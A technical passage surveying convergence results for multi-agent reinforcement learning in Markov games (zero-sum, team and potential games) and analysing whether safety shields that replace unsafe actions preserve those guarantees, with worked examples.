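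For one-state games, an easier goal is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a distribution over joint actions from which no agent would gain by committing beforehand to a fixed action. A traffic light that lets either car go with equal probability produces one if each driver would rather obey it than always go or always wait. When all agents have low regret, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of such equilibria.

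A coarse correlated equilibrium is usually easier to find than a Nash equilibrium, but in Markov games it can be just as hard. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) studied stationary policies, which depend on the current state but not on the time or the history. They prove that finding an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in such policies is PPAD-hard for two players, even with a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed accuracy, if the equilibrium condition must hold from every state. If it must hold only on average over the starting states, they prove hardness only for an accuracy that becomes finer as the number of states grows, and hardness at a fixed accuracy depends on an unproved conjecture.

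The proof uses games in which the players take turns, so only one of them has a choice in each state. This leaves nothing to correlate, so a coarse correlated equilibrium is the same as a Nash equilibrium. Each state offers two actions, and the probability of choosing the second represents a number between 0 and 1. The rewards and transitions in each small group of states force these numbers, at any equilibrium, to obey the rule of one gate in a circuit. Finding an equilibrium of the whole game therefore solves the circuit, a problem known to be PPAD-hard.

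This left open whether the problem is hard only because the players take turns. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that the problem is just as hard when one player controls all the transitions but both affect the rewards, so that they do have something to correlate.

If the agents' policies may depend on the step number, a coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to compute by working back from the last step. Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns one without knowing the game in advance. The number of training episodes it needs grows with the largest number of actions any single agent has, rather than with the number of joint actions. For ten agents with five actions each, the relevant number is 5 instead of almost 10 million. But the proven bound also grows with the tenth power of the number of steps per episode, so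 it is more a guarantee about growth rates than a practical estimate.

Computational hardness limits how fast agents can converge, but it does not rule out convergence. If a learning rule had easily computed updates and always came close to a Nash equilibrium within a number of updates polynomial in the game's size, anyone could solve a PPAD-hard problem quickly by simulating the agents. So unless PPAD problems are easy, every learning rule with easily computed updates is slow in some games, even if it uses memory, randomness and full information. Slow rules may still converge eventually, and Milionis and colleagues note that some systems with easily computed steps converge to points far harder to find than anything in PPAD.

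### Why a table of Q-values isn't enough

Some familiar methods fail even in games so small that computing time is no obstacle. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, gives an example with two states and a discount factor of 3/4. Player 1 acts in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. Each player chooses between "keep", which leaves the game in the same state, and "send", which moves it to the other.

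| State and action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send. Player 1 then prefers to keep, so player 2 prefers to keep, and player 1 prefers to send again. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

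At this equilibrium, player 1's Q-values for keeping and sending are both 4. They must be equal because a player randomizes only between equally good actions. But equal Q-values don't show that player 1 should send with probability 2/3 rather than, say, 1/2.

The rest of the table doesn't help either. If player 1's reward is 0.25 higher when player 1 sends and when player 2 keeps, player 2 sends with probability 1/2 instead of 5/12 at the new equilibrium, but every Q-value of both players in both states is unchanged. A method that derives the policy from the Q-values must give the same answer for both games, so it is wrong in at least one. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type (two players taking turns in two states, with at most two actions, fixed transitions and no stationary equilibrium without randomization) has a counterpart with the same Q-values but a different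 equilibrium.

They also examine value iteration, which updates the whole table at once using the known rules of the game. With several agents, each update assumes that the agents play some equilibrium of the one-step game whose payoffs are the current Q-values. In the example, if all values start at zero, the players' actions cycle: both keep, only player 1 sends, both send, only player 2 sends, and both keep again. The values never converge to those of the full game's equilibrium, whichever one-step equilibrium the method selects.

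One possible remedy is for agents to also store the value of each state. They could then tell the two games apart, since state 2 is worth 16/3 to player 1 in the original game and 5 in the altered one. Zinkevich and colleagues mention this idea but knew of no method that used it. They instead treat the cycle as a solution. If the agents use a shared clock to follow a fixed sequence of policies, that sequence can be an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by deviating at any stage.

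The result concerns methods that read policies off Q-values. It doesn't cover policy-gradient methods, which store the probabilities directly.

### Do such games occur in practice?

An engineer might object that each of these theorems needs only one bad game, and that a warehouse is unlikely to contain Jordan's game or a circuit made of gadgets. The objection has some merit. *Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) proves convergence for variants of its value-based method only in zero-sum games and games where all agents have the same interests, but in experiments the method learned correlated equilibria on a standard set of test games.

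Failures also occur outside specially built games. Zinkevich and colleagues generated two-player games with random rewards and transitions. In 26 percent of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight versions of value iteration they tried converged to a stationary equilibrium, and failures became more common as they added states. In about 99 percent of games, one of the versions settled into a cycle that was an equilibrium. As with Galla and Farmer's random games, the 26 percent isn't a failure rate for real tasks.

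A different objection is that missing the Nash equilibrium may do no harm. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) reports that in Jordan's game, two standard learning rules end up on a cycle of six joint actions. In each of the six, two of the three players choose a different action from the next player, so with $a^1=a^2=a^3=1$ the group earns 2. At the equilibrium, each player earns 1/2 on average, and the group earns 1.5. Anyone who cares mainly about reward might prefer the cycle, although its constant changes make the agents' behaviour harder to predict.

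Both objections are reasonable for a particular task, but they are not enough to defend the claim that a shield preserves convergence for any learner in any game, which must hold for all tasks.

### Excluded, or only missing

| Guarantee for every finite game | Status |
|---|---|
| A smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule without memory converges stably to Nash equilibrium | Impossible |
| A continuous, deterministic rule without memory converges robustly to the set of Nash equilibria, even with shared payoffs | Impossible |
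| Uncoupled agents reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the number of agents | Impossible |
| Agents quickly find a Nash equilibrium, or a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in a Markov game | Impossible unless PPAD problems are easy |
| Uncoupled agents with random search eventually reach a Nash equilibrium | Proved for one-state games |
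| Agents learn a coarse correlated equilibrium in policies that depend on the step number, in polynomial time | Proved for Markov games with finite tables |

None of these rows covers the methods that engineers usually put behind shields. Deep multi-agent learners choose actions at random and often reuse stored experience, so the two theorems about deterministic rules don't apply to them directly. They also aren't the special search procedures for which eventual convergence is proved. These results don't rule out that such learners eventually converge in a wide range of games, but there is no general proof that they do. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), known proofs of convergence to Nash equilibrium are typically limited to games with special structure. For games without coincidental ties, Milionis and colleagues conjecture that constructing a deterministic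 convergent rule is always as hard as the problems in PPAD, but even this remains open.

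## In which games is convergence proved?

Researchers have proved convergence for three main classes of games: two-player zero-sum games, where the players' rewards are opposite; team games, where all agents receive the same reward; and potential games, where one common function tracks what each agent gains by changing its own policy. Outside these classes, most proofs reach only a weaker kind of equilibrium or require the agents to start close to a Nash equilibrium. The proofs below assume that agents use tabular methods and see the full state. When agents learn behind a shield, these proofs apply only if the shielded game belongs to the relevant class.

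### Zero-sum games

Suppose one player hides a 1-point or 3-point coin, and the other wins the coin by guessing which it is. Each cell lists the guesser's payoff first.

| | Hides 1 | Hides 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Guesses 3 | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |

A guesser who says "1" three quarters of the time earns 0.75 on average, whichever coin the other player hides. The hider can hold the guesser to 0.75 by hiding the 1-point coin three quarters of the time, so 0.75 is the value of the game. In a zero-sum Markov game, the players' rewards are opposite in every state, and every state has a value of this kind.

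Littman's minimax-Q, from 1994, uses these values to repair the convergence proof for Q-learning. Each player stores an estimate for every joint action $(a,b)$, so each state has its own payoff table. In the update, the value of the next state's table replaces the maximum:

$$\hat Q(s,a,b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\hat Q(s,a,b)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\,\mathrm{val}\,\hat Q(s',\cdot,\cdot)\big].$$

If two tables differ by at most $d$ in every cell, their values also differ by at most $d$, because a mixture that guarantees $v$ in one table guarantees at least $v-d$ in the other. The errors therefore shrink by the factor $\gamma$, as they do for a single learner. The target no longer moves, because the value of a game doesn't depend on how the opponent currently plays. With suitable step sizes, the estimates converge to the true values if the players try every joint action in every state infinitely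 often. A player then finds an equilibrium policy by solving each state's table.

Minimax-Q requires each player to see the other's actions. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its agents observe only the state and their own actions and rewards, and needn't know that they have an opponent. Each agent updates its estimates for its own actions quickly and its estimates of the states' values slowly, for example with step sizes $n^{-0.9}$ and $n^{-1}$ on the $n$-th visit to a state. The slow updates keep the payoffs in each state nearly constant while the players adapt to each other. The agents choose actions with a softmax rule, whose randomness damps cycles much as forgetting did in Galla and Farmer's games.

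If this randomness fades slowly enough, the value estimates and a weighted average of past policies converge to an equilibrium with probability one. This requires that play can reach every state from every other, whatever the agents do. If only some sequences of actions connect the states, the agents have to keep a minimum amount of randomness, and they end up only near an equilibrium. The theorem gives no convergence rate and doesn't establish that the latest policies converge.

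### When the latest policies converge

Recent work on zero-sum games focuses on the last iterate, the policies the players are actually using. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, measures progress by the duality gap, which is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating alone. For players who don't see each other's actions, a 2023 algorithm guaranteed convergence at a rate slightly slower than $t^{-1/9}$ after $t$ rounds. Zhang improves this rate to $t^{-1/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many rounds, down from more than 500 times.

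Convergence is difficult because each state's payoff table includes estimates of future rewards, which change as the players learn. If the estimates changed after every round, the table for a rarely visited state could change many times before the players returned to it. Zhang's algorithm waits until every state has supplied at least one new observation, then changes the estimates by a limited amount. A moving average that updates faster filters out noise. A penalty on very small action probabilities steadies the policies and fades more slowly when the value estimates lag behind.

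The theorem assumes that, under every pair of fixed policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some number $L$. The bound grows quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 100. But if each player has five actions, the bound falls below 100 only after about $10^{14}L$ rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound therefore shows how the error eventually shrinks, but an engineer can't use it to decide how long to train.

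*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) concerns zero-sum games on networks, which can have more than two players.

### Team games

Agents in a team game have no conflict of interest, but they can still get stuck at a suboptimal equilibrium. In the following game, from Claus and Boutilier's 1998 work on cooperative learners, both agents receive the number in the cell.

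| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose each agent at first expects the other to choose at random. The first agent then chooses row 3, which averages 1.7, and the second chooses column 3, which averages 3.7. Together these choices earn 5. The first agent discovers that row 2 would earn 6, and after it switches, the second discovers that column 2 would earn 7. Now neither can improve alone. To reach 11, both would have to switch to action 1 at once, and an agent that tries it alone earns −30.

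In a team Markov game, all agents receive the same reward in every state. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, guarantee convergence to an equilibrium in such games by dividing training into long phases. During a phase, every agent keeps its policy fixed except for occasional random actions. Each agent therefore faces an ordinary MDP, so Q-learning works as it does for a single learner. At the end of the phase, an agent whose policy is no longer close to a best reply switches with a certain probability to one that is, and otherwise keeps its old policy.

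This reluctance to switch prevents a simple kind of cycle. Suppose two agents earn 1 if they choose the same of two actions and 0 if they choose different ones. If they start with different actions and both always switch to their best reply, they swap actions forever. If each instead switches with probability 1/2, each phase has a 50% chance that exactly one of them switches, which makes their actions match.

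The theorem covers all weakly acyclic games. In these games, the agents can reach a deterministic equilibrium from any deterministic joint policy by switching policies one at a time, each to a best reply that improves its own result. Team games have this property, and so do Markov potential games with finitely many states, as *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) notes. Matching pennies doesn't, because it has no deterministic equilibrium.

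With sufficiently long phases, the agents are at an equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired. If the phases also grow long enough over time, the policies themselves converge with probability 1. Each agent needs to observe only the state and its own actions and costs. However, all agents must change phase together, and the exploration rate must stay below a limit that agents can't calculate without knowing the game.

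The theorem allows the agents to settle on 7 instead of 11. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) points out that the earlier algorithms are not guaranteed to reach the team's optimum, and it presents one that is.

### Potential games

The agents in a potential game can have different rewards. Suppose two warehouse robots can each drive at normal speed or fast. Driving fast raises a robot's own reward by 1, whatever the other does, but lowers the other robot's reward by 3.

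| | Robot 2 normal | Robot 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 normal | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Robot 1 fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The number of robots driving fast is a potential function for this game, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Whenever one robot changes its speed, its own payoff and the potential change by the same amount. Both robots therefore end up driving fast and earning 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both drove at normal speed. A rising potential doesn't necessarily make the agents better off.

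Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define the Markov version in terms of whole policies. A game belongs to the class if there is a function $\Phi_s$ such that, for every state $s$, every agent $i$ and all policies,

$$\Phi_s(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-\Phi_s(\hat\pi^i,\pi^{-i})=V^i_s(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-V^i_s(\hat\pi^i,\pi^{-i}).$$

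Every team Markov game qualifies, with the common return as its potential.

A game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if the payoff table in each state has a potential. In one of their examples, agent A earns 2 in every round spent in state 0, and agent B earns 2 in every round spent in state 1. The actions don't affect the immediate rewards, so each state on its own is trivially a potential game. But the game stays in its current state if the agents' actions match and moves to the other if they differ. The agents are therefore playing matching pennies over the next state, and the game has no deterministic equilibrium, whereas every Markov potential game has one.

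### Why small gradient steps can't cycle

Suppose the robots drive fast with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The first robot's expected payoff is

$$V^1=3+p-3q=(p+q)+(3-4q).$$

The first bracket is the potential. The second depends only on the other robot, so it disappears when the first robot works out how its payoff changes with $p$. The same split exists in every Markov potential game. Each agent's return is the potential plus a term that the agent can't influence, and hence

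$$\nabla_{\pi^i}V^i=\nabla_{\pi^i}\Phi.$$

When all agents take a gradient step on their own returns, they jointly take one gradient step on $\Phi$. If a step gives an agent invalid probabilities, the agent moves to the nearest valid policy. Doing this separately for each agent gives the same result as doing it jointly.

A gradient step could still overshoot, but not if it is small enough. Let $\beta$ limit how quickly the gradient of $\Phi$ can change, let $\eta$ be the step size, and let $d$ be the change in the joint policy. The slope contributes a gain of at least $\|d\|^2/\eta$, and the curvature takes away at most $\beta\|d\|^2/2$. Therefore

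$$\Phi(\pi_{t+1})-\Phi(\pi_t)\ \ge\ \Big(\frac1\eta-\frac\beta2\Big)\|d\|^2,$$

which is positive if $\eta<2/\beta$ and the policy has moved at all. To complete a cycle, the agents would have to return to an earlier policy and so to an earlier value of $\Phi$. They can't, because every step that changed the policy raised $\Phi$.

Since $\Phi$ is bounded, the total gain can't exceed a fixed amount, so if there are many steps, at least one must be very short. At a very short step, no agent can gain much from a small change to its policy. With the other agents' policies fixed, each agent faces an MDP. In an MDP, if small changes can't improve a table-based policy much, large ones can't either, provided the starting states give the agents some chance of visiting every state. The agents are therefore close to a Nash equilibrium.

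Matching pennies has no potential. If the players' probabilities of heads differ from one half by $x$ and $y$, their payoffs are $4xy$ and $-4xy$. A potential would need a slope of $4y$ in $x$ and $-4x$ in $y$, so its mixed second derivative would have to equal both 4 and −4.

Leonardos and colleagues show that with exact gradients, the agents come within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium in a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. With gradients estimated from sampled play, the number is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of updates by 64 instead of 4. In the sampled version, each agent uses only the state and its own actions and rewards. Both results guarantee that at least one policy reached during training is near an equilibrium, but not necessarily the last policy.

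The researchers also tested eight agents that repeatedly chose among four locations. The agents earned more in a crowd, but if more than four gathered in one place, everybody's rewards dropped until the agents had spread out again. All ten runs reached the expected equilibrium with a step size of 0.0001, several thousand times larger than the theorem permits, so the theorem's limit was much lower than necessary in this game. At 0.001, learning no longer converged consistently.

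### General games

Hu and Wellman's Nash-Q (2003) extends minimax-Q to games outside these classes. Each agent observes all agents' actions and rewards and keeps a table for every agent. The update uses the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium of the next state's tables instead of the minimax value. However, a small change in the tables can change these payoffs a lot. If driving fast earned a robot 0.01 more than driving normally, both robots would drive fast and earn 0.01 each. If it earned 0.01 less, both would drive normally and earn 3 each. A 0.02 change in the table shifts the equilibrium payoff by 2.99, so the errors need not shrink.

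Hu and Wellman's theorem excludes such jumps by placing a strong condition on every table that arises during learning. Either every table must have an outcome that gives each agent its highest possible payoff, or every table must have an equilibrium at which no agent is harmed if the others deviate. The agents must also use that equilibrium in their updates. The first case resembles a team game and the second a zero-sum game. Because the condition applies to estimates that change throughout training, an engineer can't check it from the game's rules alone.

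Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, avoid this condition by aiming for a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each agent stores a value for every state and step. It chooses actions with an algorithm that keeps regret low even against an opponent who sets the rewards, so the proof doesn't require the other agents to behave in a stable way. Agents observe only the state and their own actions and rewards. They need roughly

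$$\frac{H^5SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the largest number of actions any one agent has. With 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and $\varepsilon=0.5$, this is 200 million episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of agents enters only through a logarithm.

V-learning outputs a mixture of past policies. To use it, the agents pick a past episode at random and play the policies they had then. At each later step, they jump to another episode in which they visited the current state at that step. All agents must share a random seed so that they make the same jumps. The convergence guarantee doesn't cover deploying only the final policies.

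*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts the method to games in which an agent's reward depends on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions. The number of episodes grows as it does for V-learning. The paper leaves Nash equilibria to future work.

### Starting close to an equilibrium

In a general game, the latest policies can still converge to a Nash equilibrium if they start near a suitable one. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) requires the agents' combined gradient to point at least partly towards the equilibrium from every nearby joint policy. Matching pennies narrowly fails this test because its gradient, $(4y,-4x)$, is always at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium.

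If the condition holds, small policy-gradient steps converge to the equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The agents can estimate their gradients from their own rewards. Convergence can't be certain, because an unlucky series of samples may drive the policies out of the region where the gradient leads back to the equilibrium. It also can't be guaranteed from every starting point, because the game may have other equilibria or cycles that attract play.

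The result is stronger for a strict equilibrium, where no agent randomizes and any agent that deviates alone does worse. A modified method reaches such an equilibrium exactly after finitely many updates. Each agent keeps a running total of its gradient steps, which need not be valid probabilities, and plays the valid policy closest to that total. In the robots' game, the total for "fast" keeps growing after the probability of driving fast has reached 1. Eventually it is so large that a few misleading samples can't change the policy.

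A strict equilibrium can be poor, as when both robots drive fast. Engineers also usually don't know where the equilibria are or how close to one the agents must start to converge to it.

### From the theorems to deep learning

| Class of game | Algorithm | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Minimax-Q | Values converge to those of an equilibrium | Players see each other's actions and keep trying all joint actions |
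| Two-player zero-sum | Decentralized Q-learning (Sayin and colleagues) | Values and average policies converge | Every state stays reachable; two suitable step sizes |
| Two-player zero-sum | Regularized value learning (Zhang) | Gap of latest policies shrinks as $t^{-1/4}$ | Bounded expected travel time between states |
| Weakly acyclic, including teams | Q-learning in phases (Arslan and Yüksel) | Latest policies converge to an equilibrium, possibly a poor one | Shared phases that grow long enough; limited exploration |
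| Markov potential | Independent policy gradient (Leonardos and colleagues) | Some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates | Exact gradients; very small steps; chance of visiting every state |
| General, with restricted tables | Nash-Q | Values converge to those of an equilibrium | Strong condition on every table during learning |
| General | V-learning (Jin and colleagues) | A mixture of past policies approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium | Shared random seed when the agents act |
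| General, near a strict equilibrium | Policy gradient (Giannou and colleagues) | Latest policies reach the equilibrium with high probability | Close enough start; small steps |

Two common deep methods don't fit any row. Multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG) gives each agent a critic that sees all agents' actions during training, which removes part of the non-stationarity, as in minimax-Q. But the critic estimates the value of the agents' current policies, so its target changes as they do. The critic is also a neural network that learns partly from stored experience, and the tabular proof covers neither.

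In independent PPO, each agent runs proximal policy optimization on its own experience. This is closest to the independent policy gradient of Leonardos and colleagues, and part of their argument still applies in a potential game. If each agent has its own network, the term it can't influence drops out of its gradient. Sufficiently small, exact gradient steps on a smooth network would therefore raise the potential and couldn't cycle.

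However, they could still stop at a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium, as other policy-gradient methods with neural networks can. Even a steady rise in the potential isn't guaranteed, because PPO estimates its gradients from samples, reuses each batch for several updates and limits policy changes with its own rule. Giannou and colleagues also leave neural-network policies to future work.

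## Does a shielded game keep the guarantees of the original game?

A shielded game keeps the original game's convergence guarantee if it stays in the class of games that the convergence theorem covers. Zero-sum games stay zero-sum, and team games stay team games, under any fixed shield that gives no penalties. Potential games stay potential games if each agent has its own filter. However, a centralized shield can turn a potential game in which learning converges into a game in which it cycles.

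If a shield is fixed and the learner observes its state, shielding any MDP produces another MDP, so a proof that covers all MDPs still applies. Such a shield also turns any Markov game into another Markov game, but most convergence theorems cover only some Markov games, and the definition of a shield doesn't guarantee that a game covered by a theorem will still be covered after shielding.

V-learning is an exception, because its guarantee covers all Markov games with finitely many states and actions. If the agents observe the shield's state and the punishments are bounded, V-learning approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the shielded game for any fixed shield. The proven bound on the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the number of states, so a shield with 100 internal states can multiply that bound by 100.

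### One agent's view of a centralized shield

The convergence argument of Alshiekh and colleagues requires a post-posed shield to replace unsafe actions by a rule that stays constant over time. A centralized shield can meet this requirement for joint actions and still fail it for each individual agent. Let $\sigma^i(s,a)$ be agent $i$'s part of the executed joint action. When agent $i$ proposes $a^i$ in state $s$, the shield executes action $b$ for it with probability

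$$\sigma^i_t(b\mid s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}\pi^{-i}_t(a^{-i}\mid s)\,\mathbf 1\big[\sigma^i(s,a^i,a^{-i})=b\big].$$

The shield is fixed, but the other agents' policies $\pi^{-i}_t$ change as they learn, so this probability changes too. In the corridor, for example, the shield corrected orange's "left" less often as blue learned to move away.

If each agent's filter depends only on the state and that agent's own action, the formula no longer includes the other agents' policies, and each agent's replacement rule is constant. The environment still changes as the others learn, but the shield adds no further changes.

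### Zero-sum and team games

A shielded zero-sum game is still zero-sum, and a shielded team game is still a team game, no matter whose action the shield changes. In a zero-sum game, the two players' rewards add up to zero for every joint action, including the one the shield substitutes. In a team game, all agents likewise receive the same reward for every joint action.

Punishing agents individually breaks both the zero-sum and the team-game arguments. If the shield subtracts 1 point from one player's reward in a zero-sum game, the rewards add up to −1 instead of 0. In a team game, the punished agent receives a lower reward than its teammates. A designer can avoid this by adding the subtracted points to the opponent's reward in a zero-sum game, or by giving every agent the same penalty in a team game.

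Equal penalties also preserve the structure of a potential game. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) proves that a Markov potential game remains one if all agents receive the same penalty for each unit of a shared cost. The penalty adds the same term to every agent's return, so adding that term to the old potential gives a new one. The same reasoning applies to equal penalties from a shield, provided the shielded game has a potential without them. However, agents are then penalized for each other's mistakes, which makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own proposals were unsafe.

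A theorem's other conditions must also hold in the shielded game. For example, the convergence theorem for the decentralized Q-learning of Sayin and colleagues requires every state to be reachable from every other state. A shield that never lets a robot return to a storeroom violates this condition, even if the game is still zero-sum.

The equilibrium can also change. In the coin-guessing game without a shield, the guesser wins 0.75 points per round on average at equilibrium. If a shield replaces "hide 3" with "hide 1", the guesser can always guess 1 and win 1 point per round. Minimax-Q still converges, but to the value of the shielded game.

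### Potential games with one filter per agent

In the example of the two warehouse robots, both ended up driving fast and earned 1 each. Suppose each robot has a speed limiter that replaces "fast" with "normal". Both robots then drive at normal speed whatever they propose, and they earn 3 each. The limiters improve the outcome, and the game still has a potential function.

To prove this for any one-state potential game, let $u^i$ be agent $i$'s payoff and $\Phi$ the potential. Write $g^i(a^i)$ for the action that agent $i$'s filter executes, and $g(a)$ for the resulting joint action. If agent $i$ changes its proposal from $a^i$ to $\hat a^i$, only its own executed action can change. The definition of a potential game therefore gives

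$$u^i\big(g(a)\big)-u^i\big(g(\hat a^i,a^{-i})\big)=\Phi\big(g(a)\big)-\Phi\big(g(\hat a^i,a^{-i})\big).$$

So $\Phi(g(a))$ is a potential for the shielded game.

In a Markov game, the same idea applies to whole policies. Together, agent $i$'s policy and its filter produce an executed policy

$$(g^i\pi^i)(b\mid s)=\sum_{a^i:\,g^i(s,a^i)=b}\pi^i(a^i\mid s),$$

which gives each action $b$ the total probability of all the proposals that lead to it. This is an ordinary policy for agent $i$ in the original game, and it doesn't depend on what the other agents propose. The return in the shielded game is thus the original return of the executed policies. Since the original potential $\Phi_s$ works for all policies, it works for these, and $\Phi_s(g^1\pi^1,\dots,g^N\pi^N)$ is a potential for the shielded game.

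The proof assumes filters without memory. If a filter uses information from earlier steps, the executed actions depend on the past, but the definition of a Markov potential game covers only policies that depend on the current state. The argument extends to such filters only if the original potential also covers policies that depend on the past, as a team's shared return does.

A one-state potential game remains a potential game if each agent's punishment depends only on its own proposal, because the punishments can all be added to the potential. This generally fails in a Markov game, because another agent's policy can change agent $i$'s punishments by affecting how often agent $i$ visits states where its filter punishes it.

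Even then, any equilibrium of the game with punishments is also an equilibrium of the game without them, as long as each filter leaves the actions it allows unchanged. The argument for a single learner applies to each agent separately, because an agent can avoid its punishments without affecting anyone else.

Weakly acyclic games, for which Arslan and Yüksel proved convergence, are less robust to shielding. For example, suppose matching pennies has a third action, "pass". A player who passes always earns 2, and a player who shows a coin to someone who passes earns 0. Any player who isn't already passing can improve by switching to "pass", so the game is weakly acyclic. If separate filters replace "pass" with "heads", the game becomes ordinary matching pennies, which isn't weakly acyclic. The convergence theorem then no longer applies, even though each filter depends only on its own player's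 action.

### How a centralized shield can start a cycle

With a centralized shield, an agent that changes its proposal can also change what another agent executes. The proof for separate filters then no longer applies, and convergence can fail, as an invented example shows. Two agents each choose A or B, and only the joint action AA is unsafe. Agent 1's action and payoff are listed first.

| Proposed joint action | No shield | Shield executes AB for AA and fines agent 2 | Shield executes BA for AA and fines agent 1 |
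|---|---|---|---|
| AA | −3, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| AB | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| BA | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| BB | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Without a shield, this is a potential game. The potential is 0 at AA, 1 at AB, 3 at BA and 2 at BB. Agent 1 does better with B whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2's best reply to B is A, so the only equilibrium is BA. Small gradient steps lead there.

Now suppose that whenever the agents propose AA, the shield changes agent 2's action to B and deducts a penalty of 1 point from agent 2's payoff for the change. The payoffs for AA become those for AB minus the penalty, which is $(1,-1)$. At BA, agent 1 can now raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by proposing A, because the shield executes AB instead of AA. Without the shield, the same move would have lowered agent 1's payoff by 3 points.

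From AA, agent 2 gains 1 by switching to B. Agent 1 then gains 1 by switching to B, agent 2 gains 1 by switching back to A, and agent 1 gains 1 by switching back to A, which returns the agents to AA. In a potential game, the gains around such a loop must add up to zero, because the potential returns to its starting value. Here they add up to 4, so no potential exists.

The only equilibrium is for each agent to propose A with probability 1/2. Let the actual probabilities be $\tfrac12+x$ and $\tfrac12+y$. Agent 1's payoff rises at rate $2y$ as $x$ increases, and agent 2's rises at rate $-2x$ as $y$ increases. Simultaneous gradient steps of size $\eta$ therefore give

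$$x'=x+2\eta y,\qquad y'=y-2\eta x,\qquad x'^2+y'^2=(1+4\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Play spirals outward, as it does in matching pennies. With $\eta=0.05$, agents that start at a distance of 0.1 from the equilibrium are 0.5 away after about 324 steps. They never settle, although the shield is fixed, has no memory and prevents every unsafe action.

If the shield instead replaces AA with BA and fines agent 1, the payoffs for AA become $(-1,1)$. Whatever the other agent does, agent 1 now gets 1 more by choosing B, and agent 2 gets 1 more by choosing A. With the same step size, the agents reach BA from any starting point within 20 steps.

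Both shields change only one agent's action, so both satisfy ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' rule that a shield should change as few actions as possible. The safety game used to build a shield contains no rewards, so a designer cannot use it to choose between the two corrections. A single learner can converge with any fixed substitute action, but here the choice of substitute determines whether the agents converge.

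### What the punishment contributes

The shield destroys the potential even without the fine. If it executes AB in place of AA and fines no one, the payoffs for AA are $(1,0)$. Agent 2 then gains nothing by switching from AA to AB, but the gains around the loop still add up to 3.

Small gradient steps nevertheless converge in this version. Proposing A never lowers agent 2's payoff, so agent 2 shifts towards A until agent 1 also prefers A. In the end, agent 1 always proposes A and the shield always executes AB. AB isn't an equilibrium of the original game, because agent 1 could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by switching from AB to BB. In the shielded game, agent 2 proposes A often enough that switching to B wouldn't raise agent 1's payoff.

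Any fine $c>0$ for agent 2 brings the cycle back. In the only equilibrium, agent 1 proposes A with probability $1/(1+c)$ and agent 2 proposes A with probability 1/2, and gradient steps again lead away from this equilibrium. For a single agent with a permissive shield, a punishment could only break ties between proposals with the same result. Here, agent 2 can't escape the fine just by proposing what the shield would execute, because when it proposes B, agent 1's best reply changes, and then so does agent 2's preferred proposal.

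A fine can also help. If the shield executes BA when the agents propose AA and imposes no fine, the gains around the loop add up to 1, so that game has no potential either. Fining agent 1 exactly 1 point brings the sum to zero and restores a potential. Without the fine, agent 1 would lose nothing by proposing A instead of B. The fine therefore also makes BA a strict equilibrium, so Giannou and colleagues' theorem about strict equilibria then applies.

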